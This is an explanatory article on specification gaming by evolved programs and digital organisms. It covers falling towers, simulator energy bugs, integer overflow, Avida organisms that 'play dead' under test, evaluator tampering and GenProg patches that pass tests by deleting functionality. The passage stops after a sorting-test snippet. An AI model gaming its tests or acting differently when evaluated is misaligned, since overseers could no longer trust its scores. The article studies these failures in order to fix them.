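# How Evolved Programs and Digital Organisms Exploit Their Fitness Tests, Penalties and Safeguards

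## How evolutionary systems are scored, and what counts as gaming

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting candidates. The candidates can be programs, robot controllers, circuits or lens designs, and engineers use the method when a solution is easier to test than to design. Since the early 1990s researchers have also built populations of digital organisms, self-replicating programs that compete for processor time or memory. In both settings selection favours whatever scores well or copies itself fastest, and quite often that is something the experimenter did not want.

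In *Avida*, a chapter on the software platform of the same name, Ofria and Wilke reduce the basic loop to five steps: create random candidates; evaluate each one and score its quality, or fitness; select a subset, mainly by fitness; vary the selected candidates by changing them randomly or recombining parts of them; and return to the evaluation until some candidate is good enough. Experimenters specify what they want mostly through the evaluation. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into the score used for selection. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including code, simulator, test data, files and hardware.

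*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The computer runs each controller, records the distance, and breeds from the controllers that moved the robot farthest. Because the computer measures only distance, any controller that moves the robot far enough will leave descendants, even if the robot doesn't walk.

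### Selection with and without a stated goal

A fitness function determines which candidates reproduce, much as a horse breeder decides which animals to mate. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with a setup closer to natural selection, in which the experimenter sets no target and writes no fitness function. Digital organisms in such a system have to copy themselves, and those that copy faster come to occupy more of the available space.

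Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, was the first system of this kind to work. Ray started it with a single program 80 lines long. Copies filled the memory, copying errors produced variants, and the system removed the oldest programs to make room for new ones. As Ofria and Wilke recount, the programs then began to shrink, because shorter ones take less time to copy. Some programs lost essential parts of their own code and ran the missing parts from their neighbours' memory, which Ray recognised as parasitism. It would be odd to call this gaming, because Ray had set no task for the parasites to subvert.

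The two modes overlap, because a system with an explicit fitness function also selects for surviving the copying process. Lehman and colleagues describe how this affected early work in genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs. The programs kept growing, and most of the growth was junk code that researchers could delete without changing what a program did. No fitness function had rewarded length, but a random change that lands in junk code does no damage, so bloated parents more often had children that worked as well as they did. Even a perfect fitness function would therefore not be the only pressure on the population.

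### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology, and *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes it as the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. Avida grew out of Adami's attempt to make Tierra's organisms do arithmetic. He monitored each organism's numerical inputs and outputs, and gave it extra processor time when an output equalled the sum of two inputs.

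An Avida organism consists of a genome and a small virtual computer that executes it. The genome is a list of typically 50 to 1,000 instructions from a default set of 26. Any sequence of these instructions is a legal program, so a mutation can make an organism useless but cannot stop its code from running. To reproduce, the organism allocates new memory, copies its genome into that memory one instruction at a time, and divides. The copy instruction writes a random instruction in place of the correct one with a probability the experimenter chooses. After the division, Avida puts the offspring into one of a fixed number of cells, and any organism already there dies.

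The experimenter guides evolution in Avida through merit, a number that determines how fast an organism's virtual processor runs. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. In the default environment, an organism raises its merit by performing any of nine logic operations on input numbers, including simpler ones such as AND and NAND. Each operation counts only once per reproductive cycle. Avida checks only whether the output is correct for the inputs, not how the organism produced it.

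Selection ultimately acts on replication speed, which depends on merit and on the number of instructions in one replication cycle. Suppose an organism needs 400 instructions to reproduce and a mutation adds 20 more that perform a logic task. If the task doubles merit, the organism replicates 2 × 400/420, or about 1.9, times as fast as before. If the task raises merit by only 3%, the rate falls to about 0.98 of what it was, and selection will tend to remove the mutation. Avida thus falls between the two modes of selection. The experimenter sets how much merit each task earns, but, as *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* stresses, replication rates follow from how each genome runs in its environment.

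Which operations are rewarded strongly affects what evolves. Ofria and Wilke report an experiment with 100 populations on the evolution of EQU, a demanding operation that tests whether two numbers are equal. Fifty populations earned a reward for EQU alone, and none evolved it. The other 50 also earned rewards for eight simpler operations, and 23 of them evolved EQU, each with a different program.

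Avida delays rewards to close a loophole. An organism's speed stays constant through each reproductive cycle, and the rewards it collects take effect only when it divides, for both parent and offspring. Ofria and Wilke explain that if rewards took effect immediately, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take up the processor time and stop the whole population from replicating.

A test environment is a separate setting in which the software runs an organism alone until it produces a viable offspring or reaches a time limit. Experimenters use it to measure fitness without disturbing the population. Ofria and Wilke found that it worked well in most circumstances but did not properly reproduce limited resources or the presence of other organisms. An organism can behave differently under test wherever the test differs from its normal environment. In an extreme case, Ofria encountered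 organisms that "played dead" when tested.

### Specification gaming and its routes

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An exploit is a particular behaviour of this kind. Their examples come largely from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but the definition applies unchanged to evolution. They distinguish poorly designed rewards, bugs in simulators, and tampering with the reward. Evolving candidates can also get around safeguards that experimenters add against unwanted variants, or use information that reaches them by paths nobody planned. The table applies all five routes to an exploit to an imagined robot that an engineer wants to evolve to walk.

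| Route | What goes wrong | The imagined robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor measure | The score leaves out part of what the designer wants | The score is distance, and a very tall body covers the distance by toppling over |
| Faulty simulator | The simulated world permits what the real one forbids | A foot sinks into the floor, and the collision code throws the robot forward |
| Tampering with the evaluator | The candidate alters the code or files that produce its score | The controller overwrites the file that holds the distance |
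| Evading a safeguard | Unwanted variants get past a rule meant to remove or penalise them | An inspection rejects robots that hop, and this one hops only after the inspection |
| Unintended channel | Information travels by a route the designer did not provide for it | The obstacles always come in the same order, and the controller steers by that order with its sensors idle |

The toppling robot has a real precedent. When Karl Sims, a pioneer of evolved virtual creatures, scored speed across the ground, he got tall bodies that fell over. Keeping the routes separate is useful because each needs its own fix. A bad distance formula has to be corrected, and a results file that the controller can write to has to be locked. The routes can also combine. A robot that hops only after the inspection needs a way to detect the inspection, usually through an unintended channel.

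Whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on what the designer intended, and intentions are often vague until someone has to spell them out after a strange result. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome to unwelcome and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Lehman and colleagues describe a borderline case from digital evolution, in which Antoine Cully's team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest gait at every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no robot could walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Formally, this resembles an exploit because it meets the literal requirement in a way nobody foresaw. Lehman and colleagues reasonably class it as a legitimate solution,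 because the team wanted varied gaits for damaged robots and the robot really did walk.

Writers on these systems say that programs "cheat" or "trick" their tests, but these words don't imply intention. A random mutation changes what a program does, the evaluator gives the changed program a higher score, and the program therefore leaves more copies. The program doesn't need to represent the rule it breaks or the experimenter who wrote it. Biologists also use "cheat" in this way. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* defines cheating as a change that raises one partner's fitness above average and lowers the other's below average, so a fungus can cheat. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* likewise identifies cheaters among bacteria by counting spores. The parallel is imperfect because an evolved program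 that games its test usually has no partner to exploit, and instead undermines the experimenter's purpose.

### Goodhart's law and a simple model

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable when people optimize for it is much older than most of these experiments. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lehman and colleagues cite a similar idea from protein breeding, the first rule of directed evolution: "you get what you select for".

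A small model makes the law more precise, and shows that it comes in mild and severe forms. Write the score as F = U + E, where U is a candidate's true quality and E is the error of the test. Suppose that U and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σU or σE. Then the expected quality of a candidate with score f is

E[U|F=f] = f·σU²/(σU²+σE²)

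where E[...] stands for an expected value. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. As an illustration, let σU = 1 and σE = 2. The fraction is then 1/5, and a score of 5 predicts a true quality of only 1. The other four points are, on average, error that happened to run in the candidate's favour.

This is wasteful, but a higher score still always predicts higher quality. If an experimenter draws 1,000 candidates at random under these illustrative numbers and keeps the one with the top score, its true quality will average about 1.4, while that of the best candidate in the batch will average about 3.2. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the correlation between score and quality in the same model, among the top scorers only. With normally distributed errors, that correlation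 falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a program that puts its resources into fooling a test may well do the real task worse, which ties large errors to low quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If the covariance of quality and error is c, the fraction becomes (σU²+c)/(σU²+σE²+2c), which reduces to the earlier formula when c is zero. They assume instead that quality varies more than error, which keeps the fraction positive. Expected quality then keeps rising with the score even as the correlation among top scorers fades, a situation they call benign. In the illustration above, error varies more than quality, so this condition fails. With c = −1.5, the fraction there is −0.25, so a score of 5 predicts a quality of −1.25, and selecting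 high scorers means selecting bad candidates.

The distribution of the error matters even more than its size. Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous, but a loophole in a scoring program adds nothing to the score of nearly every candidate and a huge amount to the scores of the few that hit it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error has this general kind of heavy tail, heavier than the tail of true quality, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They warn, as a rough guide, that even if score and quality correlate at 0.99 overall, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Evolutionary algorithms usually select much less strictly than that in any one generation, but they select again in every generation, and the single candidate an experimenter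 keeps at the end is often the top scorer among many thousands.

A rare exploit can take over a population quickly. In a hypothetical example, 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every legitimate solution. An experimenter who inspects 100 random candidates before the run has about a 1% chance of seeing one, so the fitness function looks sound. But a run that evaluates 100,000 candidates will produce about 10 exploits on average. If one of them enters a population of 1,000 and its share doubles each generation, its descendants fill the population after 10 generations, because 2^10 is 1,024.

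Steady doubling is a simplification, because growth must slow once copies of the exploit compete mainly with each other. Günter Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of rounds until copies of a single best individual make up the whole population. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, an earlier paper by Goldberg and Deb, compares common selection schemes by how fast the better candidates multiply. In one of these, tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and copies the best of them. With tournaments of two, and leaving aside mutation and bad luck, the exploit would hold about 64% of the population after 10 generations and practically all of it after 13. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, by Miller and Goldberg, notes that larger tournaments favor the best candidates more strongly.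 With tournaments of five, the same takeover would need about six generations.

In tournaments of two, a single copy has roughly a one in seven chance of never being drawn in its first generation. But the run should produce ten such candidates on average, and only one has to survive. All of these figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how often exploits arise in a typical search, and the frequency surely differs from one evaluator to the next.

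### Where the cases come from

Most of the documented cases in evolutionary computation come from one collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and made the contributors co-authors. Lehman and colleagues posted the collection as a preprint in 2018 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020 with the same counts.

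The collection's great strength is that the people who ran the experiments tell the stories themselves, often citing a technical paper that readers can check. Such stories used to circulate by word of mouth at conferences. But the evidence is uneven. Some anecdotes summarise published experiments with measurements, while others rest partly on personal communication or on memories of work done more than twenty years earlier.

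Only some of the collection's 32 anecdotes involve gaming. Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four groups. Misspecified fitness functions and "unintended debugging" (the exploitation of software or hardware bugs) contain most of the exploits. The other two groups cover valid solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble biology.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues can't be used to estimate how often fitness functions fail. The organisers asked for surprises and then picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the ordinary runs in which the fitness function worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way" in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners. Their experience gives this judgement some weight, but they offer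 no measurement to support it and suggest a survey as future work. They also infer from the number and variety of examples that surprise is common, which does not follow when the examples were chosen for being surprising.

Exploits can also be undercounted. Lehman and colleagues note that scientific papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if no others had taken place. An exploit that a researcher found and fixed along the way therefore usually goes unreported. An exploit that nobody noticed could not enter the collection, and may have been published as a good result.

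## High scores from loopholes in measures and simulators

In 1994, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures built from connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive their joints. Lehman and colleagues describe how he scored each creature on land by its average ground speed over a ten-second life, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and toppled over, and some added a somersault to carry the movement further. This behavior did not come from a bug, since the computer had measured their speed correctly.

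A tall creature can score well for speed just by falling over. When a uniform pole 10 m tall topples about its foot, its centre moves 5 m sideways, which averages 0.5 m/s over a ten-second test. Each extra metre of height adds 0.05 m/s, and the pole needs no muscles or control. If it starts with a lean of one degree and its foot doesn't slip, the fall takes a little over four seconds. A creature that then lies still gains no more distance, so one that rolls on into a somersault scores higher.

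Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before scoring began. He switched off the muscles and the friction with the ground, then waited until the centre of mass stopped sinking. Without friction the ground cannot push a body sideways, so a tower's centre of mass drops straight down, and the tower has no height left to fall from when scoring starts.

He took similar care with swimming. One hard push at the start could have given a creature a decent average speed, so Sims gave more weight to speed late in the test. He also measured distance from the starting point, which made swimming in circles a poor strategy. Creatures exploited falling again in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), where pairs competed for control of a cube and some grew very tall and dropped onto it. He responded by starting taller creatures further back.

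### Two ways to mismeasure a jump

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, tried two measures of jumping, and each had its own loophole. His creatures, like Sims's, evolved in body and behaviour together. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) presents an algorithm that evolves robots this way, with neural networks controlling them.

His first measure for jumping was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Lehman and colleagues report that this mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but that it occasionally produced a tall tower that never moved. If a jumper's centre of gravity starts halfway up its body, at 7.5 cm, and rises by 7 cm, the jumper scores 14.5 cm. A uniform tower 30 cm tall has its centre of gravity at 15 cm, so it scores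 higher without moving.

Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored zero, because its lowest block stayed on the ground. Some creatures in the new experiments scored almost ten times as well. They were also extremely tall, and Krčah found out why only when he watched them move. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high enough to earn a high score without a jump.

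Both exploits use height that the creature has at birth, as Sims's fallers did. The second also depends on when the lowest block is chosen. Krčah tracked the block that was lowest at the start, wherever it went afterward. Sims scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the computer finds the lowest part again at every moment, the somersault fails, because the head is now the lowest part and it is on the ground. A static tower fails too.

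### What experts leave unstated

Anyone can see that a tower falling over isn't walking, but in specialised fields only an expert may be able to see the fault. Experts know many things about a good solution that nobody has written into the fitness function, and Lehman and colleagues attribute several cases to this gap. Experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to rule them out.

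Their best-known example is a lens more than 20 metres thick. It came from the monochromatic quartet, a contest problem that the organisers of a 1990 lens design conference set for participants. Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page on the winning design, gives the rules: four elements of one type of glass, a focal length of 100 mm, and a field of view of 15 degrees. The top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same, so some designers suspected that nobody could do better.

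A team at Université Laval in Quebec used evolution to do better. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) report a blur spot of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the earlier design's 0.00218 mm. The evolved lens was also 23 metres long, or 230 times its focal length. In their entry to a competition for human-competitive results, Gagné and colleagues present the design as proof that the 1990 conference had missed the optimum, and do not mention the lens's length.

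It is debatable whether this lens exploits a loophole. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), which analyses a conventional solution, concedes that that solution isn't practical but says the problem did not require it to be. If the organisers only wanted a hard optimisation puzzle, a 23-metre lens is a fair answer, but it is absurd if somebody wants to build it.

In their 2020 account, Lehman and colleagues also overstate the result, saying that the evolved design beat the earlier ones "by a factor of two" when the improvement was 23%. The team that evolved the design had a second lens that was nearly twice as good as its human-designed rival, and Lehman and colleagues may have merged the two.

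That second lens is the better evidence because the team measured the effect of the missing knowledge. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, compared an evolved camera lens with one that a professional had designed in about 40 hours. Both met the client's specification, and the evolved lens's calculated spot of focused light was about half as wide.

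They then simulated the manufacture of each lens 20 times, with small random errors in thickness, glass and alignment. The errors enlarged the professional's spot by 300% on average and the evolved lens's spot by 850%. Half of the professional's lenses would have a spot below 25 micrometres, and half of the evolved lenses would have one below 34. A single error in the thickness of one element could enlarge the evolved lens's spot by 1,500%, compared with 109% for the worst single error in the professional's design. With only 20 simulated copies of each lens, the percentages are rough, but the differences are large and all favour the professional's design.

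Thibault and colleagues were not surprised, because they had given the search no measure of robustness. A designer rejects fragile shapes from experience, partly through a feel for shape that is hard to quantify. The team proposes adding manufacturing tolerances to the criteria, so the search must trade some sharpness for robustness.

In one geological case, scores on a standard criterion differed widely from expert judgement. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues wanted to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. *Non-parametric identification of geological models* (Schoenauer, Ehinger and Braunschweig, 1998) gives the general form of such problems. A known function turns a geological model into a result, such as a recording of echoes, and the task is to find a model whose result matches the one observed. Many different models can match about equally well,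 and most of them are nothing like real geology.

Schoenauer's fitness function was a criterion that geologists commonly used, based on how well the waves line up. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved layouts scored very highly and delighted the team until an expert looked at them. He saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take for a solution. The shapes may have come from the encoding. In the 1998 work, Schoenauer and colleagues described rock with Voronoi diagrams, which divide space into cells according to which of a set of points is nearest. In three dimensions, these cells are polyhedra.

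The criterion had probably worked for geologists because they applied it only to layouts that already looked geologically plausible. An evolutionary search also tries implausible layouts, so researchers have to build that restriction into it. Duquet and Schoenauer (2008) did some of this in later work on a related problem, *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, by giving the algorithm domain knowledge such as the fact that seismic waves travel faster at greater depth.

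### How a simulator creates energy

Some of Sims's simulated swimmers exploited a physics error caused by the method he first used to compute motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, they swam at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

A simulator works out positions and velocities at separate instants, a short time Δt apart. In the simplest method, explicit Euler integration, the program assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their present values for the whole step. Consider a weight on a spring, at distance x from its resting point and moving with velocity v. Its natural rate of oscillation is ω, in radians per second, so its acceleration is −ω²x. One Euler step gives the new values

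x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the weight, per unit of mass, is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Put the new values into this formula, and the terms that contain the product xv cancel. What remains is

E′ = (1 + ω²Δt²)E

A real spring without friction keeps its energy constant, but here the energy grows at every step. A graph of x against v/ω shows why. The true motion follows a circle, but each Euler step moves along a tangent and so lands slightly outside the circle.

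With ω = 10, or about 1.6 beats per second, and Δt = 0.01 seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 100 steps, or one simulated second, the weight has about 2.7 times its original energy. At ω = 1, the energy grows by only 1% over the same second. At ω = 50, or about eight beats per second, each step multiplies the energy by 1.25, and after one second the energy is about five billion times its original value. A simulator of this kind can therefore look accurate for ordinary movements but make very large errors for fast ones.

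Water resistance increases the contrast between slow and fast parts. Suppose that drag adds an acceleration of −γv. The growth factor becomes roughly 1 + ω²Δt² − γΔt, so a part gains energy only if ω²Δt is greater than γ. With γ at 0.5 per second and the same time step, a part with ω = 1 loses energy, as it should, and so does any part with ω below about 7. A part with ω = 10 gains spurious energy faster than drag removes it. Small parts are more likely to gain energy, because a lighter weight on the same spring oscillates faster.

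These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because a creature's limb is not a spring and its controller can drive it at whatever rhythm has evolved. They fit the account in Lehman and colleagues, where the Euler method worked well for typical motion but errors accumulated in faster motion. Sims later used a Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the acceleration several times within each step, estimates the error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

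His jumping creatures exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two of its body parts touched at their corners in a certain way. A careful definition of jumping did not prevent this, because the creature really did leave the simulated ground.

### Steps, overflows and stacked atoms

Nick Cheney's team later evolved soft robots in a simulator that set its time step automatically. It estimated that bodies with more cells would make the simulation less stable, so it gave them a smaller step. Bodies with few cells got a large step, which saved computing time. Lehman and colleagues describe how the evolving robots shrank to only a few cells and then vibrated quickly across the ground.

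The large time step let the robot's lowest cells sink into the floor before the program detected a collision, so they did no work against the floor on the way in. The program then pushed them out, which gave them free energy. In a finer simulation, the push would only have returned the work the cells had done while sinking. A cell moving down at 1 m/s sinks 1 mm in a step of 0.001 seconds, but 1 cm in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the floor acts like a stiff spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long gives up to 100 times the energy.

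Unlike in the swimmers' case, body size controlled the precision of the test. Small robots were simulated less precisely, which gave them higher scores. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size and changed how the program calculated the step.

Off-the-shelf software can have such faults too. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs and, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, reported deficiencies in the physics engines available to them. Robots in the video game NERO, which evolved while people played, developed a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game's commercial engine.

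In 1997, Robert Feldt encountered an arithmetic fault while evolving software to stop aircraft on the deck of a carrier. An aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected a long search, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator.

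The evolved controllers created an enormous force when the hook caught the cable. The value of this force was too large for the memory set aside for it, so it rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, can count up to 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to controllers that would have been catastrophic on a real deck.

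William Punch worked with physicists to search for new forms of carbon. He looked for low-energy arrangements of atoms, hoping to find something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, but the search failed because it put all the atoms on the same point.

Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but a common one shows how this can happen. The Buckingham potential sets the energy of two atoms at distance r to A·exp(−Br) − C/r⁶, where A, B and C are positive constants. At ordinary distances, the first term repels the atoms and the second weakly attracts them. As r approaches zero, the repulsive term levels off at A while the attractive term grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A search for the lowest possible energy therefore pushes the atoms together, into a region that physicists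 never reach when they start from sensible arrangements.

The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had not excluded the case. After a patch, the search returned another set of solutions with excellent energies, but these violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues classify the carbon case, like the thick lens, as a misspecified fitness function. It fits better with the simulator faults, because the physicists did want low energy, and the stacked atoms had it only in the simulator.

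### A game with nothing outside it

Q*bert is an arcade game, later released for the Atari console, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play it, using the game's score as the fitness measure. Lehman and colleagues report that the networks found two bugs.

In the first, the character lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The player earns points for the enemy and the game fails to deduct a life, so the network could repeat this until the test ended at 100,000 frames. Players already knew about this bug.

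The second bug was new, even to the game's original developers, though they had worked on a different version. After a particular sequence of moves on the first level, the game did not advance to the next. The platforms blinked, and the character collected huge numbers of points by moving around, apparently at random. The network scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous published best of around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it must have rolled over about ten times.

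This case is harder to classify than the others. The twitching swimmer relied on a simulation that got real water wrong, but Q*bert exists only as a program, so there is no original for it to misrepresent. The network played the published game by the rules its code enforces, and a person who found the same trick would have a legitimate claim to the record. It counts as an exploit if the researchers wanted evidence of skill at the game as its designers intended it, which is normally why people use Atari games as benchmarks. A table of scores would not have shown whether the network had that skill or had found a trick.

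### Two faults that need different repairs

Most of these cases fall into two groups, depending on whether the candidate would still score well if somebody built it and measured it in the real world. In the first group, it would. A real pole that falls over does move its centre sideways, and a real 23-metre lens would, in principle, form a very small spot. The computer applied the rule correctly, but a high score did not mean what the designer thought it meant. In the second group, the candidate would fail. A real twitching swimmer would get nowhere, a real bomber would tear itself apart on the cable, and real carbon atoms cannot share a point. Here the rule may have been good, but the simulation was wrong.

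The camera lens falls between a loophole in the measure and one in the simulator. Its score would have been accurate for a perfectly built lens, but no workshop builds perfectly. One can say that the fitness function omitted robustness or that the simulated factory made no errors, and the remedy is the same either way.

In clear cases, the distinction affects which fix will work. More accurate physics would not stop a tower from scoring by falling over, and might even make the fall more realistic. Rewording "swim fast" would not have stopped the twitching. An experimenter can often tell which fault is present by rerunning the top candidate with a time step half as long. In the spring example, the energy grows at a rate of about ω²Δt per second, so halving the step halves that rate. If the score collapses, the candidate was probably exploiting the integration error. A falling tower will score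 the same as before. This check would not have caught Feldt's overflow, though, and there are much broader methods for closing the gap between simulation and reality.

### Are exploits easier to find?

Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution exploits loopholes in a measure so readily because doing so is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome. Much of their evidence fits this explanation. A tower needs no controller, whereas walking needs several joints to move in the right order. Feldt's overflow appeared almost immediately in a problem he had expected to be difficult. In program repair, the empty answer that passed a test of sorting was far shorter than a working sort.

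However, the claim treats three possible advantages of an exploit as one. An exploit can have a simpler mechanism than the intended solution, be easier to reach by random variation, or merely score higher once the search has found it. Exploits often have all three advantages, but not always. The second Q*bert bug required a specific sequence of moves that had apparently escaped human players for decades. It won because it scored about forty times the previous record. Krčah's first experiments also suggest that the three advantages don't always occur together. A static tower is about as simple as a body can be, yet most of those runs seem to have ended with creatures that really jumped, and towers appeared only occasionally.

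An exploit can take over a population even when it is much harder to find than the intended solution. The hypothetical exploit that arose in 1 candidate in 10,000 would do so even if legitimate solutions were a hundred times as common, because it outscores them all. An exploit's success is therefore only weak evidence that it is simple.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici directly studied how easily evolution can reach a behaviour, though the behaviour was not an exploit. They evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers smoothly to the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards it in loops. Watson and Ficici analysed the possible settings and found that an extremely large share produced spinning. Only a tiny share produced the textbook behaviour, which needed a delicate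 balance.

Spinning was a good solution because it worked at high motor speeds, coped with differences between individual robots and rarely left them stuck in corners. So evolutionary search does tend towards solutions that occupy much of the search space, as the claim about simplicity would suggest, but this tendency produces sound designs as well as exploits. Showing that exploits are usually easier to find would require leaving a loophole open, repeating the search many times and recording how long each kind of solution took to appear. Lehman and colleagues report no such comparison.

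### Exploits as a way of finding bugs

Lehman and colleagues also see a benefit in these failures. An evolutionary search tries conditions that no programmer would think to test, which exposes faults that would otherwise stay in the software. Sims replaced his integration method, Cheney's team fixed its time step, and the Freiburg team discovered a bug in a game that people had played for decades. Even when the code is correct, an absurd result can lead experts to state requirements they had taken for granted, as the lens designers did with manufacturing tolerances.

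Evolutionary search has clear weaknesses as a debugging method. It favours only bugs that raise the score, so a bug that makes the task harder can stay hidden for longer. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen did catch one in 1996, when their simulated robot arm learned to reach its target but took five times as long as before to evolve. They saw the arm turn its elbow away from the target and whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. It moved this way because a change to the simulator had disabled the main motor.

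Small gains are even harder to notice. A millionfold increase in energy is easy to spot, but in the spring example a slow movement gains only about 10% over ten seconds, which an experimenter could easily mistake for good design. Each discovery also takes a run, a diagnosis and a patch, and doesn't show how many bugs are left. Punch's physicists gave up after two discoveries. Sims thought finding bugs this way was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical.

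According to Lehman and colleagues, the aircraft experiment gave Feldt ideas about deliberately using evolution to find bugs and explore unusual behaviour in software, and to help engineers refine their requirements. Other researchers later recognised his papers on these ideas as important early work in what became search-based software engineering, which treats tasks such as testing as search problems.

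Loopholes cause much less trouble when the search is used for testing, where the candidates are inputs to a program and fitness rises as the program comes closer to failing. For the carrier brake, a tester might evolve combinations of aircraft weight, landing speed and drum pressure, and score each one by the largest number that appears in the force calculation. The search would again move toward the overflow, which is now the result the tester wants.

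## Programs that tamper with or sidestep their tests

A simulated swimmer could exploit an error in the physics engine, but it could not change the engine. A program that runs on the same computer as its evaluator, however, can delete files, stop other processes, and use up memory that the evaluator or another candidate needs. Some such programs only exploit a weak test, as the falling towers did. Others alter the evaluator itself, which can also change the scores of unrelated candidates.

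Most of the documented cases come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches. Researchers work on automatic repair because dealing with defects is a dominant cost of maintaining software (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013, *Current challenges in automatic software repair*). The user gives GenProg a program and a set of tests. The program passes the ordinary tests, which describe behaviour that a repair must keep, but fails at least one test that exposes the bug.

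Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, describe a version that works on assembly code, the low-level instructions a compiler produces. It copies, deletes and swaps instructions that are already in the program, and recombines variants, but never invents new instructions. A variant that cannot be turned into a working file scores zero. Any other variant scores

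F = aP + bB

where P is the number of ordinary tests it passes, B is the number of bug tests it passes, and b is generally larger than a. Their benchmark programs typically had five ordinary tests and one bug test. If a = 1 and b = 10, to pick illustrative values, the original program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15.

A patch can get the full score of 15 without being a repair. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a lecture about GenProg, Weimer (2013) recalls one of its first subjects, a small web server called nullhttpd. Attackers could break in through its handling of POST, the type of request that browsers use to send data. The five ordinary tests made requests such as fetching the home page, and GenProg's patch closed the hole and passed every test by removing POST altogether. Adding a sixth test, presumably one that used POST, was enough to get a good repair,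 because removing POST would then score only 15 out of 16 under the illustrative weights. Patches that satisfy the available tests and little else later became a separate research topic.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In the programming language Python, a test with this fault might look like this:

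```python
def in_order(output):
    return all(output[i] <= output[i + 1]
               for i in range(len(output) - 1))
```

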